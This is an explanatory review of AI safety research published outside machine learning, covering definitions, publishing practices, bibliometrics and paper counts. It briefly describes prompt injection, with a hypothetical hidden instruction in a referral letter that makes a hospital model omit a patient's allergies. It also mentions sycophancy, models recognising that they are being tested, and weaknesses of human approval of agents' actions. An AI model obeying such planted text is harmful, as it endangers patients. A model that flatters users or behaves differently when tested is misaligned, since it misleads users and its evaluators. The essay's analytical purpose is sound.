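# AI safety work published outside machine learning, and the problem of finding it

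## What counts as AI safety research and where it is published

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial-intelligence systems from doing harm. Many of its best-known papers come from machine-learning researchers, who publish at their own conferences and online. Physicians, lawyers and engineers also study harm from AI. A radiologist may test how often colleagues follow a program's wrong reading of a scan, and a law professor may ask who is liable when a chatbot gives bad advice. Their articles appear in medical journals, law reviews and engineering proceedings, and might not contain the words "AI safety". Whether such an article counts as AI safety research depends on whose definition one uses.

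### Narrow and broad definitions

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, gives the plainest statement of the narrow sense. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* says the term "has come to refer primarily to technical research" on finding and avoiding unintended behaviour, as opposed to legal, political or social research. It covers three kinds of technical work. Robustness research deals with systems that generally work well but fail in certain circumstances, including under deliberate attack. Interpretability research tries to make the inner workings of a model intelligible to people. Reward learning is for cases where nobody can write the objective down as a simple score, so the model has to learn it. CSET acknowledges that the term is fuzzy and that these categories leave things out. Under this usage,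 a law review article is excluded because of its discipline, even if it could prevent a great deal of harm.

Other narrow definitions depend on the size of the harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, collect examples of what they call the Catastrophic Conception, on which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. This conception treats bias and privacy as marginal, or as part of AI ethics, the usual name for research on discrimination, accountability, privacy and other harms to people and groups. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, moved partway towards this conception in its second edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) confined that edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped the 2025 edition's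 coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. They kept labour markets and human autonomy, so the report still covers more than catastrophes.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) covers only technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do a wide range of tasks. It excludes policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Its list of harms is fairly wide and includes sexual-abuse imagery and damage to users' mental health. AI safety research in the narrow sense centers on misalignment (systems pursuing ends that their makers did not intend), misuse and loss of control of highly capable AI systems, though usage varies beyond these topics.

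Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor a much broader definition, the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think a good definition should explain why the field's central projects belong together, and its use should help to reduce harm. The second requirement matters because the label affects which projects get priority and which experts policymakers consult. They say their definition still excludes some work, such as research on the legitimacy of power and on AI's positive uses. They also hold that accountability proposals aim primarily at justice for people whom AI has harmed, rather than at prevention. This makes much legal scholarship hard to classify, since a rule that makes a developer pay damages may compensate the victim, deter other developers, or both.

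They contrast this view with an Engineering Conception, on which AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify the hazards of a built system, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to reduce the risk. On this conception, research belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. Tests of how a model handles unfamiliar inputs therefore count, but a philosophical argument about the goals of future machines and a proposal to license large models do not, although both aim to prevent harm. A hazard analysis of hospital software would count as AI safety research on either conception. An article on malpractice law might count on the Safety Conception but almost certainly would not on the Engineering Conception.

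Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reach a similarly broad view from a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They worry that tying AI safety to existential risk, such as human extinction, excludes researchers who come to the subject from other angles. The largest group of papers in their sample dealt with noise and outliers in data, a topic far removed from extinction. But they selected papers more narrowly than their conclusion suggests, discarding those whose contribution was specific to a very particular application and offered no broader insight for AI safety. That rule would probably exclude many clinical studies.

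Definitions differ even on whether defence against deliberate attacks counts as AI safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm in non-adversarial settings, which leaves attacks to the field of AI security. CSET counts defence against attackers as robustness research, and therefore as safety. Because of these disagreements, the looser term "safety-relevant work" is useful for any research that helps prevent harm from AI systems, whatever its authors call it.

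### Three kinds of safety-relevant work

Most AI safety work published outside machine learning concerns the security of models, human oversight of them, or the harm they cause in a particular profession.

Research on model security studies how an attacker can make a model misbehave and how to prevent it. A standard example is prompt injection, in which text placed in a language model's input makes it follow an attacker instead of the user or operator. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), attributes the weakness to combining untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party. The attacker can type the text into the system, which is a direct injection, or plant it in something the system will read, such as a web page, which is an indirect one. In a hospital, an attacker could add an instruction in white type to a referral letter, telling the model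 to leave the patient's allergies out of the summary.

Research on human oversight examines whether the person in charge of a system catches its mistakes. A common obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias but doesn't measure the size of the effect in practice.

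Some model flaws make oversight harder. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. If a doctor tests a hunch on a sycophantic model, the model may simply agree. Definitions of sycophancy differ too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, include flattery and excessive validation. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) mentions two researchers who changed their term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of a paper.

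Deskilling, in which people lose a skill by relying on a machine, is a good example of harm in a particular profession. In medicine, *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) uses the term for the gradual erosion of independent clinical reasoning. The one direct study Sánchez found comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Doctors there detected adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI entered routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

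### How four communities publish

Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that a discipline's boundaries shape what its members read and whom they work with. Publishing habits help keep those boundaries in place.

Machine-learning researchers treat a few annual conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and, for language technology, ACL) much as other scientists treat journals. Reviewers judge full papers, and acceptance counts as publication. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that AI safety research often appears first on arXiv, a free repository where moderators screen papers but nobody peer-reviews them. They also point to research from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and to two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where certain communities hold many of their debates. Their review did not include the forum discussions.

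Medical researchers publish in journals, whose editors send manuscripts to outside reviewers. Readers usually find these articles through PubMed, a free index run by the US National Library of Medicine. For the journals in MEDLINE, PubMed's largest part, the library tags articles with Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a fixed vocabulary in which broad headings contain narrower ones. A search for one heading can therefore find articles that use different words for the same subject. Sánchez searched with both MeSH terms and ordinary keywords, and accepted only peer-reviewed publications as primary data. Sánchez excluded preprints and studies that tested an algorithm on stored data with no clinician involved, so an arXiv paper that tries a language model on medical exam questions would be excluded for both reasons. Medical work can also be hard to find by searching for "AI safety". Sánchez's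 own keywords include automation bias, deskilling and diagnostic error, but not that term.

Law students edit most American law reviews and choose the articles, usually without outside peer review. Professors send one manuscript to dozens of reviews at once, mainly around February and August, and use an offer from one review to press a more prestigious one for a quick decision. The students then check the footnotes, which may number several hundred. Drafts circulate on SSRN, a repository for working papers, while lawyers generally find the finished articles in subscription databases such as Westlaw, Lexis and HeinOnline. Peer-reviewed law journals are more common in Europe.

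Engineers have more places to publish than any other group. Two professional societies, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), run many conferences and journals. Research on accidents and on how people handle machines also appears in specialist journals such as *Safety Science* and *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*. Expert committees also write standards, which set out agreed requirements, such as ISO 26262 on the safety of electronics in road vehicles. A standard can affect what companies build more than any paper does, though many standards cost money to read. Engineering and machine learning venues overlap, since ACM also runs FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in AI.

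The four communities work at different speeds. The times below are rough, and individual journals stray a long way from them.

| Community | Outlet | Typical time from submission to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | arXiv | A few days |
| Machine learning | Conference | About four months to a decision, seven to the meeting |
| Medicine | Journal | Four months to a year, or weeks for urgent papers |
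| Law | SSRN | Days to a few weeks |
| Law | Law review | Up to two months for an offer, then six months to over a year |
| Engineering | Conference | Six to nine months |
| Engineering | Journal | Six months to a year and a half |
| Engineering | Standard | Around three years from the first proposal |

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted their sycophancy study on arXiv on 1 October, and *Science* published it on 26 March 2026, just under six months later. Journals can be faster. Sánchez ran the last search on 20 August 2026, and the review was published on 21 October. But fast publication helps less when the underlying studies are old. The randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis at the centre of that review tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

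### What citations and co-authorship can show

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, their authors and their citations, is the obvious way to measure how far apart these communities are. Most such studies count citations or co-authorship links, neither of which records what researchers read.

A citation shows that an author knew of a work and thought it worth listing, but the author may have copied the reference from someone else's list, added it because a reviewer insisted, or cited the work only to dismiss it. A missing citation is even weaker evidence, because someone may have read a paper and cited a later review instead, or picked up the idea from a forum post. Customs also differ between fields. A law review article with 300 footnotes has room for courtesy citations that a medical journal with a cap on references does not. Two papers in review at the same time can hardly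 cite each other, so slow journals produce gaps that have nothing to do with what anyone reads.

The same caution applies to maps of science. CSET's map groups publications by their citation links. A hospital study of automation bias that cites only medical and aviation research would appear among the medical papers on such a map, however relevant it is to AI safety. Its position would accurately reflect its references but would not show whether anyone in machine learning had read it.

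Co-authorship is better evidence of contact, because people have to agree to sign the same paper. But large author lists inflate the count. The Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors, and a database that treated just 100 of them as co-authors would record 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2), including pairs who may have done no more than comment on the same draft. Sánchez wrote alone, so the review adds no link, even though it draws on human-factors research from aviation. Databases also tend to infer a person's field from their department or earlier papers, so a physician who takes a post in computer science can be recorded as a computer scientist who works with doctors.

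## Three views of what the separation costs

People who agree that these communities publish separately can still disagree about whether this does harm. On the lost-knowledge view, useful findings go to waste because the people who need them never see them. On the specialisation view, the separation is an ordinary division of labour and can even help research. On the acceptance view, researchers would discount the papers even if they found them, because fields differ on what counts as evidence and whose harm counts. These views can be held together, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a study of AI safety and AI ethics, draws on all three.

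### The lost-knowledge view

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, made the classic statement of this view in his 1986 article "Undiscovered Public Knowledge". He argued that published papers can together imply a discovery nobody has made. If one group of papers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C, anyone who read both could infer that A might affect C. If nobody reads both, the connection goes unnoticed, even though both premises are in print.

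In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge: A Ten-Year Update*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) call two such literatures complementary and noninteractive. Neither cites the other, and no later paper cites them together. They expect this to be common because specialties split when they get too big to follow. Splitting keeps each researcher's reading manageable, but the number of possible connections between specialties rises much faster than the number of specialties. Twenty specialties make 190 pairs, and forty make 780.

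Swanson's own example linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease, in which cold or emotional upset cuts off blood flow to the fingers. One set of papers showed that eicosapentaenoic acid, a component of fish oil, makes blood less viscous and has other effects on the vessels. Another set reported abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 central articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's and found no citations or other bibliographic clues connecting the two groups. As far as he could tell, nobody had suggested in print that fish oil might help these patients. He offered the idea as a lead for doctors to investigate. The two sets of findings don't prove that fish oil helps, since the effect might be too weak to matter or something else might cancel it.

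Ralph DiGiacomo and two colleagues at Albany Medical College tested fish oil on 32 patients with Raynaud's. They gave each patient twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without saying which, then cooled the patients' hands and timed how long it took for the blood flow in a finger to stop. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, improved. Among those who had an attack in the first test, five of the eleven on fish oil could not be made to have one at a later visit, compared with one of the nine on olive oil.

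In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) took an early report of the trial as support for his thesis. That seems fair, but the support is modest. The comparison of eleven patients with nine only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. DiGiacomo and colleagues also gave their own physiological reason for running the trial, which was that these fatty acids improve how blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply. They may have had the idea without Swanson, in which case the discovery was already under way.

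In addition to his work on fish oil, Swanson connected magnesium deficiency to migraine in 1988 through eleven intermediate factors. Swanson and Smalheiser report that more than twelve research groups later found either that migraine patients had low magnesium or that taking it helped them. Another of their seven cases is closer to safety research. Studies had suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser noticed evidence elsewhere that it could worsen patients' cognitive problems, and they alerted neuroscientists. Unread research may contain warnings as well as treatments. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) lists hidden refutations among the forms undiscovered knowledge can take, along with conclusions nobody has drawn and weak pieces of evidence nobody has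 combined.

The amount of this knowledge left to find is harder to estimate. All seven cases come from biomedicine, where a measurable quantity such as blood viscosity can link two literatures neatly. Good links are also rare among the possible ones. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked candidate topics for Raynaud's and migraine by the number of intermediate connections they shared with each condition. Fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's, and magnesium came 166th for migraine. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) replicated the fish-oil discovery in *Toward discovery support systems*, but they already knew what the discovery was.

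The literatures may also have been less isolated than Swanson thought. Small and Garfield (1989), in a letter with the same title as his, pointed out that he had looked only for links of one or two steps. A third group of papers, on blood, might connect fish oil to Raynaud's by a longer chain of citations. Garfield still admired the method, and in *Linking literatures* (1994) he described how Swanson used a citation index to rule out existing links before proposing the hypothesis.

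A Swanson-style chain for AI could start with a common safeguard, which is to have a person approve an AI agent's riskier actions. Experiments in medicine suggest that experts often go along with a machine's wrong advice, as the radiologists did with the false mammogram suggestions. Together, these imply that the approval step may catch fewer bad actions than its designers expect. But those designers and the researchers who run reading experiments with radiologists mostly publish in different places.

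Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make a broader case, in their 2025 review, for grounding AI safety in older work on technological safety. They mapped which terms occur together in titles and abstracts, found four clusters and matched each with an established discipline:

| Cluster in AI safety papers | Older discipline |
|---|---|
| Concern for people, health and society | Aviation and medical safety |
| Keeping learning agents within set limits | Control theory and systems engineering |
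| Coping with noisy or unusual data | Reliability engineering |
| Attacks on models and defences against them | Cybersecurity |

They think that the engineering practices and governance frameworks behind these disciplines could enrich the debate and give policymakers more robust guidance. The table makes this plausible, but two fields can work on similar problems without either having anything the other lacks, and a map of vocabulary can't identify a result that AI researchers missed. The lost-knowledge view needs specific examples of such results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later paper adds a related worry, that groups working in parallel may "rediscover" each other's concepts without knowing it.

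### The specialisation view

Thin connections between distant fields are normal. Nobody can read everything, and a radiologist who ignores conference papers on reward learning has not made a mistake. *The conservative turn in science* (2026) traced citations among subfields across all of science. At the start of the period, 49.8% of pairs of subfields from different broad domains had no citation link. By the end, almost every pair had one, but the links had hardly grown stronger. A low citation count between AI safety and medicine might therefore be normal, and anyone who calls it a gap needs to say what count one would expect.

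Some philosophers go further and argue that a community does better when its members don't all pursue the same idea. Philip Kitcher called this the division of cognitive labour in a 1990 article. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem. If all ten take the more promising one, it succeeds with probability 0.70. If only seven take it, that probability drops to 0.65, but the other three give the less promising approach a 0.30 chance. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.35 × 0.70), or 0.755. The group does better with the split, but the split won't happen if each researcher simply picks the approach most likely to succeed.

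Kitcher argued that ambition can keep scientists spread across different approaches. Science gives most of the credit to whoever succeeds first, so a scientist may try a less crowded approach even while doubting it. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, disliked the idea that good science needs people to work on theories they think are false. He proposed that limited communication could also keep scientists spread out, with each pursuing the theory that looks best to them.

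He begins with four medical researchers who must choose between a familiar treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works with the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials go slightly badly. Each result had a 0.4 chance if the new treatment is better and a 0.6 chance if it is worse. If all four see both results, each multiplies their odds on the new treatment by (0.4 ÷ 0.6)², or 4/9. The most optimistic researcher's odds fall from about 1.94 to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. Everyone is now below one half and uses the old treatment. Since they learn nothing about the new treatment by working on the old one, they never find out that they were wrong.

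Even when the new treatment is better, both results are discouraging 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the optimist had seen only her own result, her probability would have stayed at about 0.56, and she would have tried the new treatment again.

The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats this over many rounds:

1. Each simulated agent starts with a random belief about whether the new option is better.
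2. In every round, each agent takes the option that it currently rates higher and gets a partly random result.
3. It sees its own result and those of its neighbours in the network, and revises its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence.
4. The run ends when every agent has gone back to the old option, or when every agent is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

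Zollman made the new option the better one and ran each network 10,000 times. In the cycle, agents form a ring and see only the agents on either side, while in the complete network everyone sees everyone. The cycle settled on the truth more often, but the complete network got there much faster. A wheel, which is a cycle plus one agent in contact with all the others, fell between the two in both reliability and speed. Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six agents and found that density, the share of possible links that exist, was the best single predictor of success, with sparser networks doing better. In a sparse network, a run of bad luck discourages only a few agents, and the others keep testing the new option.

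This is the best formal argument that separation can help, but it fits AI safety less well than it first appears. Zollman's sparse networks are still connected, so good results spread slowly around the ring but reach everyone, and he warns against cutting the network in two. If medicine and machine learning exchange almost nothing, the model gives no reason to think they benefit from the separation. His agents also all work on the same question with the same two options, whereas a hospital researcher and a machine-learning researcher usually ask different questions.

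The result is also fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had set the old option to succeed 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, a difference that is very hard to detect. With ten agents each making 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage dropped below two percentage points when the new option succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. More agents or more trials per round also shrank it. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, agents identified the better option in every run on the cycle and in 99.12% of runs on the complete network, but they took 1,977 rounds on average on the cycle and 20 on the complete network.

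A sparse network helps only when the problem is hard, with nearly equal options, few researchers and scarce data. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues see better remedies than restricting what researchers share. Researchers could be more stubborn or more willing to explore, or they could agree on how much data they need before they give up on a theory. These measures preserve variety and still let everyone use all the evidence. By the same reasoning, small clinical studies of AI may benefit more from some independence than do automated tests that can run on a model thousands of times.

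Later work has not produced a general rule. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, in *Experimentation in Networks*, use a different model, in which a success proves that an idea is good. As the network gets denser, agents' long-run information gets worse, while their welfare peaks at an intermediate density. In the simulations in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026), fully connected and hierarchical groups gained the most accuracy, while rings and other sparse networks improved more gradually. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now writes that there is no unequivocal answer to whether more connections are good or bad, because it depends on the learning problem. Together, these results support only a fairly weak version of the specialisation view, that some groups sometimes benefit from some distance.

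A better argument for separation may be that it makes agreement between fields more informative. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) warns that when members of a field come to share methods and problems, successful replications can give a false sense of certainty, because each new study has the same blind spots as the last. If law professors and computer scientists reach the same conclusion by different routes, that conclusion deserves more confidence than one supported by two studies from the same laboratory. But even teams that have never heard of each other are not fully independent if they test the same chatbot, because its peculiarities can affect both sets of results.

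Another reason for specialists not to worry about unread papers is that the findings may not apply to their problem. The Singapore Consensus excludes narrow systems, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review excludes single-application papers, which fits this reasoning. A study of a program that reads mammograms covers one task and one kind of error. People who worry about advanced general systems want to know what happens when a model can write code, use tools and act for hours without supervision, possibly while it recognises that someone is testing it. The mammogram program can't do any of that, so its safety record is poor evidence about more general systems.

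This argument is stronger for machines than for the people who use them. A doctor's tendency to trust a confident suggestion may not depend much on what kind of software produced it. Medicine took up research on automation bias from aviation, although a cockpit has little in common with a radiology reading room. Findings about human oversight are probably the most likely to apply to advanced systems, while results about the accuracy of a particular medical model may not be useful once that model is replaced.

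### The acceptance view

Swanson found the link between fish oil and Raynaud's and published it in a biomedical journal, and a trial later supported it. Yet *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, a recent review of Raynaud's, mentions fish oil only among alternative treatments, after ginkgo and several Chinese herbal formulas, as something that may ease symptoms, citing DiGiacomo's trial. The reviewers' caution is reasonable, given how small the trial was. But publishing a finding, and even testing it, is not enough to make it part of ordinary practice.

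Swanson's method had a similar fate. *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge* (Spasser, 1997) traced which authors had used his ideas and for what, and found significant attention from his own field, library and information science.

People who hold the acceptance view expect much the same for safety-relevant work, even with perfect search tools, because each community has its own idea of a convincing result. A machine-learning researcher might object that the mammogram experiment used no real AI model. A medical reviewer might reject a demonstration of prompt injection because it involved no clinicians and appeared as a preprint. A law review article may rest entirely on statutes and court decisions, which neither would recognise as data. Each standard makes sense in its own field. The mammogram experiment didn't need a real model because it was about how radiologists behave,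 and the prompt injection demonstration didn't need clinicians because it was about the software.

Status matters too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how research communities guard their boundaries by deciding who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues are prestigious and which problems deserve funding. They are writing about AI safety and AI ethics, which are much closer to each other than either is to cardiology or contract law. The same habits could be at least as strong between more distant fields, although they don't test that.

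Researchers also differ over whose harm counts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that ethics researchers have long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers have dealt mainly with risks they anticipate from more capable systems. A reader can accept all of a study's results and still set it aside because the harm is outside their remit. For example, a careful study of racial bias in hospital software would fall outside the scope of the second *International AI Safety Report*. Likewise, a hospital ethics committee may set aside work on loss of control over AI because it regards the risk as speculation and wants to know about the patients on the ward.

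Researchers are often right to discount evidence, which weakens this view. If mammogram studies really do have little bearing on advanced agents, a safety researcher who ignores them is exercising judgement, and the specialisation view explains the behaviour just as well. To show that acceptance is an obstacle, one would have to find researchers rejecting work relevant to their own question for reasons unrelated to its quality. Medicine's borrowing from aviation also suggests that the barrier can change, since doctors accepted evidence about pilots, at least after other doctors had run similar experiments on doctors.

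### The factual questions that divide them

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as whose harm matters most, and counting papers can't settle that. Much of the rest is about facts, the simplest being how much safety-relevant work exists outside machine-learning venues. If there are only a few dozen papers, little knowledge can be lost. A large number would make the lost-knowledge view possible but wouldn't prove it, because the papers might be repetitive or poor.

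All three views allow for some distance between the fields, but how much matters. Zollman's argument depends on at least a little communication, so near-total isolation would count against the specialisation view as well as worry those who fear lost knowledge. Any measure of that distance also has to allow for Small and Garfield's point that a third literature can connect two others that never cite each other directly.

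The content of the outside papers is probably the most important thing to check, and that requires reading them. If the lost-knowledge view is right, they should contain results that would change what an AI safety researcher does, such as evidence that a proposed safeguard fails with real users. If the specialisation view is right, the findings should be mostly specific to certain products and professions.

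Repetition is harder to judge. When two fields reach the same finding, the later work is wasted if reading the earlier work would have been enough, but useful if it used different methods or different systems. Anyone counting duplicates has to check how each team got its result to tell these cases apart.

Finally, the views differ on whether better search would change what researchers do. Those who believe in lost knowledge expect researchers to use relevant papers once they have them, while those who hold the acceptance view expect researchers to stop after the abstract. One could test this by sending relevant papers from outside machine learning to a random half of a group of researchers and comparing what the two halves did next.

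## How much safety-relevant work appears outside machine-learning venues

Published counts of AI safety papers from 2019 to 2024 range from 445 to about 56,000. They differ mostly because they are based on different definitions and sources, so subtracting one from another doesn't show how much safety work appears outside machine learning.

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET. Its Research Almanac, an online dashboard of research trends, lists 11,829 AI safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation. It puts their share at 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall, or between 55,000 and 57,700 because ETO rounds the share. A project from August 2026 classified every paper that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted, and found 585 on AI safety in the same six years. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025),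 in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus, a large commercial index of journals and conference papers, for two phrases, and their yearly figures add up to 445.

| Count | Where it looks | What it accepts | Papers, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles in any field | A broad definition, which a trained model applies | About 56,000 |
| Conference classification | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | A narrow definition, which a language model applies | 585 |
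| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus | "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords | 445 |

### A broad classifier and a narrow one

ETO defines AI safety research as work on making sure that AI systems in real use do what their makers intend, with minimal harmful side effects. ETO calls this definition "broad by design", and it covers alignment, monitoring of AI systems, robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and user training. A study of how to teach radiologists to question a program could therefore qualify. Arguments about what fairness means usually don't qualify, and neither does most research on privacy. Public policy papers are less likely to qualify than technical ones, so even the largest count probably leaves out a lot of legal scholarship.

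ETO's *Documentation* of its article database explains how the classifier works. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed only 75% of the time. ETO then developed 83 simple rules, most of them based on certain words, venues or years, and used them to provisionally label the 2,806 articles and 15,000 others about AI. It trained a statistical model on these provisional labels and ran it on the English-language articles that another model had already tagged as AI research.

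When ETO tested the model against the staff's labels, 73.1% of the articles it picked were correct (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the articles it should have found (its recall). If those rates held for the whole database, about 41,000 of the 56,000 articles would be genuine and the model would have missed another 10,000 or so, making the true total around 51,000. The rates may well not hold, because the staff took some of their articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, and a classifier usually produces a larger share of false alarms where the thing it looks for is rarer.

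Recall could also be worse in medicine and law, because the model that tags AI research was trained on arXiv, which doctors and lawyers use much less than computer scientists do. The tagging model might easily miss the mammogram experiment, which used no real AI model.

ETO's figures also change between editions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gave about 45,000 articles for 2018–2023, 30% of them with American authors, or roughly 13,500. The current edition replaces 2018 with 2024, which should have raised the American figure, but it fell to 11,829. ETO changed its data sources and its method of identifying authors' employers between editions, which seems a likelier explanation than a decline in American research.

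The conference project used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026 into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The classes were AI safety, which here means misalignment and the risks of frontier models; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, and the largest topics among them were interpretability (657) and alignment training (457). The safety share rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 data did not yet include NeurIPS papers. Three quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, years that ETO's current figures don't cover.

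Comparing the 585 with the 56,000 does not establish that 99% of AI safety research appears outside the three conferences, because the two projects would label many of the same papers differently. For example, ETO could count a NeurIPS paper on explaining why a model rejected a loan application as AI safety, while the conference project would probably put it under explainability. ETO's total also includes arXiv preprints, papers from language-technology and computer-vision conferences, and articles in computing journals. Hardly any of these are the medical, legal and engineering work that machine-learning researchers might be missing.

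The figures do support a weaker claim, that there is a substantial AI safety literature, on ETO's definition, beyond the three conferences. Those conferences accepted 31,566 papers in 2019–2024. Even on the unrealistic assumption that ETO counted all of them as AI safety, more than 24,000 of its articles would have appeared elsewhere. Allowing for false positives at the rate found in ETO's own tests leaves about 9,000. Much of this work may still be computer science. One sign of engineering work is that Robert Bosch, a German engineering company that makes car parts, has 93 articles in ETO's data, more than the chipmaker Nvidia with 83.

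Larger samples of conference papers wouldn't show how much safety-relevant work appears outside machine-learning venues. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a content analysis of 69,290 papers, drew 76.5% of them from machine learning, 21.1% from language technology and only 2.5% from conferences on ethics and society.

### What a search for the phrase finds

Azmi and colleagues' search at least covers every discipline. It returned 608 records from 1995 to June 2025, with yearly numbers rising from 38 in 2020 to 198 in 2024. Scopus assigns subjects according to the journal or proceedings, and a paper can have several:

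| Subject | Papers | Share of the 608 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 455 | 75% |
| Engineering | 163 | 27% |
| Mathematics | 141 | 23% |
| Arts and humanities | 77 | 13% |
| Social sciences | 77 | 13% |
| Medicine | 40 | 7% |

In Azmi and colleagues' data, computer science accounts for 40.3% of subject labels, not of papers. The more useful figure here is the 153 papers, a quarter of the total, that have no computer science label. Scopus files law under social sciences, so at most 77 of the papers can be in law journals. The engineering figure is harder to interpret, because a machine-learning paper in an engineering journal gets the same label as a hazard analysis.

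A phrase search, however, measures a field poorly, even within machine learning. This one found 17 papers in the NeurIPS proceedings and 8 in *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, the series that carries ICML's papers, whereas the conference project found hundreds at these conferences and ICLR. If so many machine-learning papers on AI safety don't use the phrase, or aren't in Scopus, the search probably misses an even larger share of the work by doctors and engineers, who use different terms for the same problems.

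The search also returned papers that have little to do with AI safety, such as the fifteenth most cited, a review of methods for monitoring batteries in aircraft. Medical papers are a small part of the sample, but two of the sample's four most cited papers appeared in health journals. One, in *BMJ Global Health*, discusses threats from AI to human health and existence, and the other, in *Frontiers in Digital Health*, argues that chatbots are not ready for clinical use.

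### Counts in medicine

Medicine has the best figures of the disciplines outside machine learning, though most of them cover AI in general rather than safety. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine for 2019–2024, about 10% of all AI research in English. This implies around two million AI articles, so 56,000 safety articles would be 2.8% of the total. If medical articles dealt with safety just as often, there would be about 5,600 of them. This guess is generous because most articles count towards their three best-matching subjects, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac, so a computer science paper that tests an algorithm on X-rays can easily count as medicine.

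Counts of language-model research in medicine are lower, partly because their sources are stricter. In *Mapping the generative era*, Peng, Tuo and colleagues (2026) searched twelve biomedical categories of Web of Science, another commercial index, and kept only peer-reviewed articles and reviews in English. They found 4 papers for 2022, 198 for 2023, 696 for 2024 and 1,327 for 2025, covering every use of language models, not just safety. Their categories don't include medical informatics, where one would expect to find a lot of research on hospital software.

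The choice of index alone can considerably change how many papers a search finds. *ChatGPT-related research in medical education* reports that searches on one narrow topic returned 767 records in Web of Science and 1,266 in PubMed. After off-topic papers were removed, 532 remained from Web of Science and 898 from PubMed.

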